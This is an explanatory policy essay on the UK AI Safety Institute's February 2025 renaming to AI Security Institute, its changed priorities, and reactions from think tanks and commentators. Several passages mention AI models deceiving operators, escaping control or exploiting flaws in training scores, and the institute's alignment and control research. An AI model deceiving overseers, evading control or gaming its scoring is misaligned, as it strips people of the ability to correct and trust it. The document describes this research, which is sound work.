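The AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, continuing the series that Sunak had started at Bletchley Park. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, on the first morning people were already discussing a leaked draft of the final statement, which contained no firm commitments and barely mentioned the aims of Bletchley. Later that day The Times reported that the United States had told the organisers to leave out existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out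 humanity), environmental effects and the United Nations. On the second day JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the declaration, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). The United States and Britain refused. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, quotes the UK government's explanation that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal well enough with national security. If that was the real reason, Britain found the declaration too weak, whereas Vance objected to caution about AI.

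On 13 February Axios reported that Britain was about to take "safety" out of the institute's name. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", and announced the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference. Members of Congress also wanted to rename the American AI Safety Institute, and Axios reported later that month that it might soon lose staff.

### What Kyle changed, and why

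In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The press release also called the announcement a "reset" and promised a "revitalised" institute, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's statement.

One definite change was a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would research crimes that people commit with AI, including making child sexual abuse images, and how to stop them. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images. This work has little to do with the newest frontier models, because an offender can use an older model adapted for the purpose. The team therefore moved AISI's work a little towards crimes that were already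 happening.

The government also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle explained his reasons in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on", such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In the letter, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he cited no evidence for this. He also pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most for national security.

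Kyle's account of the institute's history is only partly right. The institute's founding paper listed bias among the effects on society it would test for, and its staff had run the experiment on careers advice for richer and poorer teenagers. But bias was never prominent in its work. In its *Fourth progress report*, published before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the institute said its latest tests had covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Freedom of speech wasn't among the four areas in the founding paper, so the institute gave up nothing by ruling it out. Ministers were probably trying to reassure people, especially in Washington, who suspected that "AI safety" meant policing opinions.

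Kyle said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or checking that a system is fit to use. Neither is an obvious replacement for testing by AISI. If an unreleased model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, AISI's staff are well placed to find out before the public does, because they have early access to it.

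In less noticed passages of the statement and letter, Kyle instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He would have had no reason to include this warning if he had wanted AISI to stop studying loss of control.

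The agreement with Anthropic appeared in the same press release. Another part of government, the new Sovereign AI unit, had arranged it. The two sides were to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and the government hoped to sign similar agreements with other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would explore how its assistant Claude could help government agencies, and would keep working with AISI on evaluations.

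Meyer (2025) combined the two announcements in one Fortune headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*. The decisions were separate, but the government had invited the comparison by presenting AISI as a tester of dangerous models on the same day that it welcomed one of the developers as a partner in public services.

### Chalmers and Air Street

There is no known signed reaction by Chalmers to the renaming. He and Benaich both signed the 2 February issue of Air Street's monthly newsletter, twelve days before the renaming was announced. The next issue, on 2 March, has only Benaich's name on it in the archive of his *Guide to AI*.

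Benaich covered the Paris summit in that issue, which Air Street Press (2025) also published. He called Vance's speech "punchy", said he "loved" it, and noted that "Team Safety" had largely been sidelined. He didn't mention AISI's new name. None of the titles Air Street Press lists for the first months of 2025 is about the new name, nor is any of the five newest Chalmermagne issues on Reletter.

A month before the renaming, Air Street Press described the political pressures behind such a move in its unsigned essay on the cooling of the safety debate. It expected the incoming Trump administration to care little about safety, and observed that technology companies were hurrying to present themselves as champions of American values. The essay was about companies, but the British government had reasons to want good relations with Washington too. Air Street also thought the institutions created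 during the arguments of 2023 had made a lasting difference.

### How others read the change

Hogarth, still AISI's chair, supported the government's account, saying in the press release that the institute had focused on security "from the start". Elsewhere he said it still took seriously the risk of losing control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, went further and called the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". When the institute opened, there had been strong pressure to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety. Transformer argued that this had made agreement harder, since Republicans who disliked one part of a package would reject all of it. It also bluntly attributed the change mainly to a wish to please Trump.

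These claims are compatible, because a government can choose a word to please an ally and carry on with the same research. Kyle was not giving way on everything, since the weekend before Munich he had told The Times that Labour would make its voluntary testing agreements compulsory and that Trump would not object. The government has still not introduced a law to do this. If it gave up anything important to please Washington, it was more likely this law than AISI's research, though the delay may have had other causes.

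Politico, which Transformer quoted, found that AISI had edited its website too. It had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. It had also replaced "public accountability", one of its reasons for testing models, with keeping the public "safe and secure". This last edit is the most worrying, because an institute can try to keep people safe without telling them anything.

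The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the change a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). "Safety" covers harm of any kind, including from faulty machines, while "security" usually implies an attacker. The Center thought that AISI would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect systems that fail by themselves, perhaps while running a power grid or a water supply. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

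The Center published this on the day of the announcement. Its description fits the list of risks in the press release, but not Hogarth's remark about control or Kyle's statement ten days later. Part of the criticism still holds, though. AISI studies whether a model might deceive its operators or escape their control, which is a different problem from a model giving a grid operator bad advice by mistake. Under the government's sectoral approach, the energy regulator and the company using the model are mostly responsible for preventing such mistakes. The new name makes it less likely that AISI will help them.

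Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more concerned about the armed forces. The press release had said AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Khlaaf (2025) pointed out that frontier models can be hacked and that an enemy might extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate this, but warned that "superficial scrutiny" could lead to military systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

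According to Kyle's letter, AISI and the defence laboratory were assessing advanced AI for scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. This is different from approving a system for soldiers to use. Khlaaf's warning would apply if the Ministry of Defence began to treat a good result from AISI as permission to buy. There is no public evidence that it has, but such evidence would be slow to appear for military purchases. Her point about industry already applies, because AISI depends heavily on the companies for access.

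Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name. In *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, MacKenzie quotes him as saying that it could change as long as the work went on.

### The institute's work since then

Most of the work continued. The table compares the founding paper and the spring 2024 tests with the example research areas on the UK AI Security Institute's website in late 2026.

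| Subject | Before the renaming | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | In the founding paper and the 2024 tests | Listed as cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological weapons | In the founding paper and the 2024 tests | Not among the examples, though AISI still tests for biological risks |
| Safeguards | In the founding paper and the 2024 tests | Listed |
| Loss of control | In the founding paper; the 2024 tests covered autonomous systems | Listed as alignment, control and autonomy |
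| Manipulation | In the founding paper | Listed as human influence |
| Bias | In the founding paper | Excluded since February 2025 |
| Crimes such as fraud | No separate team | Criminal misuse team announced in February 2025; not among the examples |

Loss of control now takes up three of the seven examples. AISI also now looks for remedies as well as measuring the danger. Its researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended, and on control, which means supervising systems that may not. This work continued straight after the renaming. FAR.AI's *2025 Q1* (2025), an update from a safety research organisation, records that AISI supported a workshop on control in London on 27 and 28 March 2025, six weeks after Munich.

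Irving's account of his job is also evidence against a retreat. In *Reflections on AISI* he says he came to spend about 80% of his time advising most of the research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and the rest on alignment. He is hardly neutral, but he was already leaving when he wrote this.

The clearest evidence is the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, to researchers in fields from cognitive science to information theory. The UK AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project* that today's methods of training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems. Bengio is one of the project's advisers.

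Another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, supports the fund's interest in provable guarantees. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, so a capable model may exploit a flaw in the scoring that its developers missed. A mathematical proof could rule this out for every case that meets its assumptions, which passing many tests can't do. But it is uncertain whether anyone can find useful proofs about systems as large and messy as frontier models. Irving thinks no single approach to alignment is very likely to work, which is a reason to fund many.

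He also gives a reason to pay people outside the companies. When he left DeepMind, he assumed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside an AI developer. He now calls this "a bad take", because the companies' safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies. He has an interest in saying so, since he is about to start a non-profit for alignment research, but he also knows both settings well.

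However, the fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with charities, investors and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Their support makes more research possible, but it also gives AISI another tie to firms whose models it tests. Khlaaf wanted to keep this kind of partnership separate from evaluation. Because the backers share the cost, the £27 million is a poor measure of what the British government has spent.

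A government that had lost interest in catastrophic risk would be unlikely to organise a fund like this, so Transformer's reading has held up better than Fortune's headline. A sceptic could reply that research grants are an easy commitment because they require nothing of a company about to release a dangerous model. The compulsory testing that Kyle was still promising the weekend before Munich would have placed an obligation on such a company.
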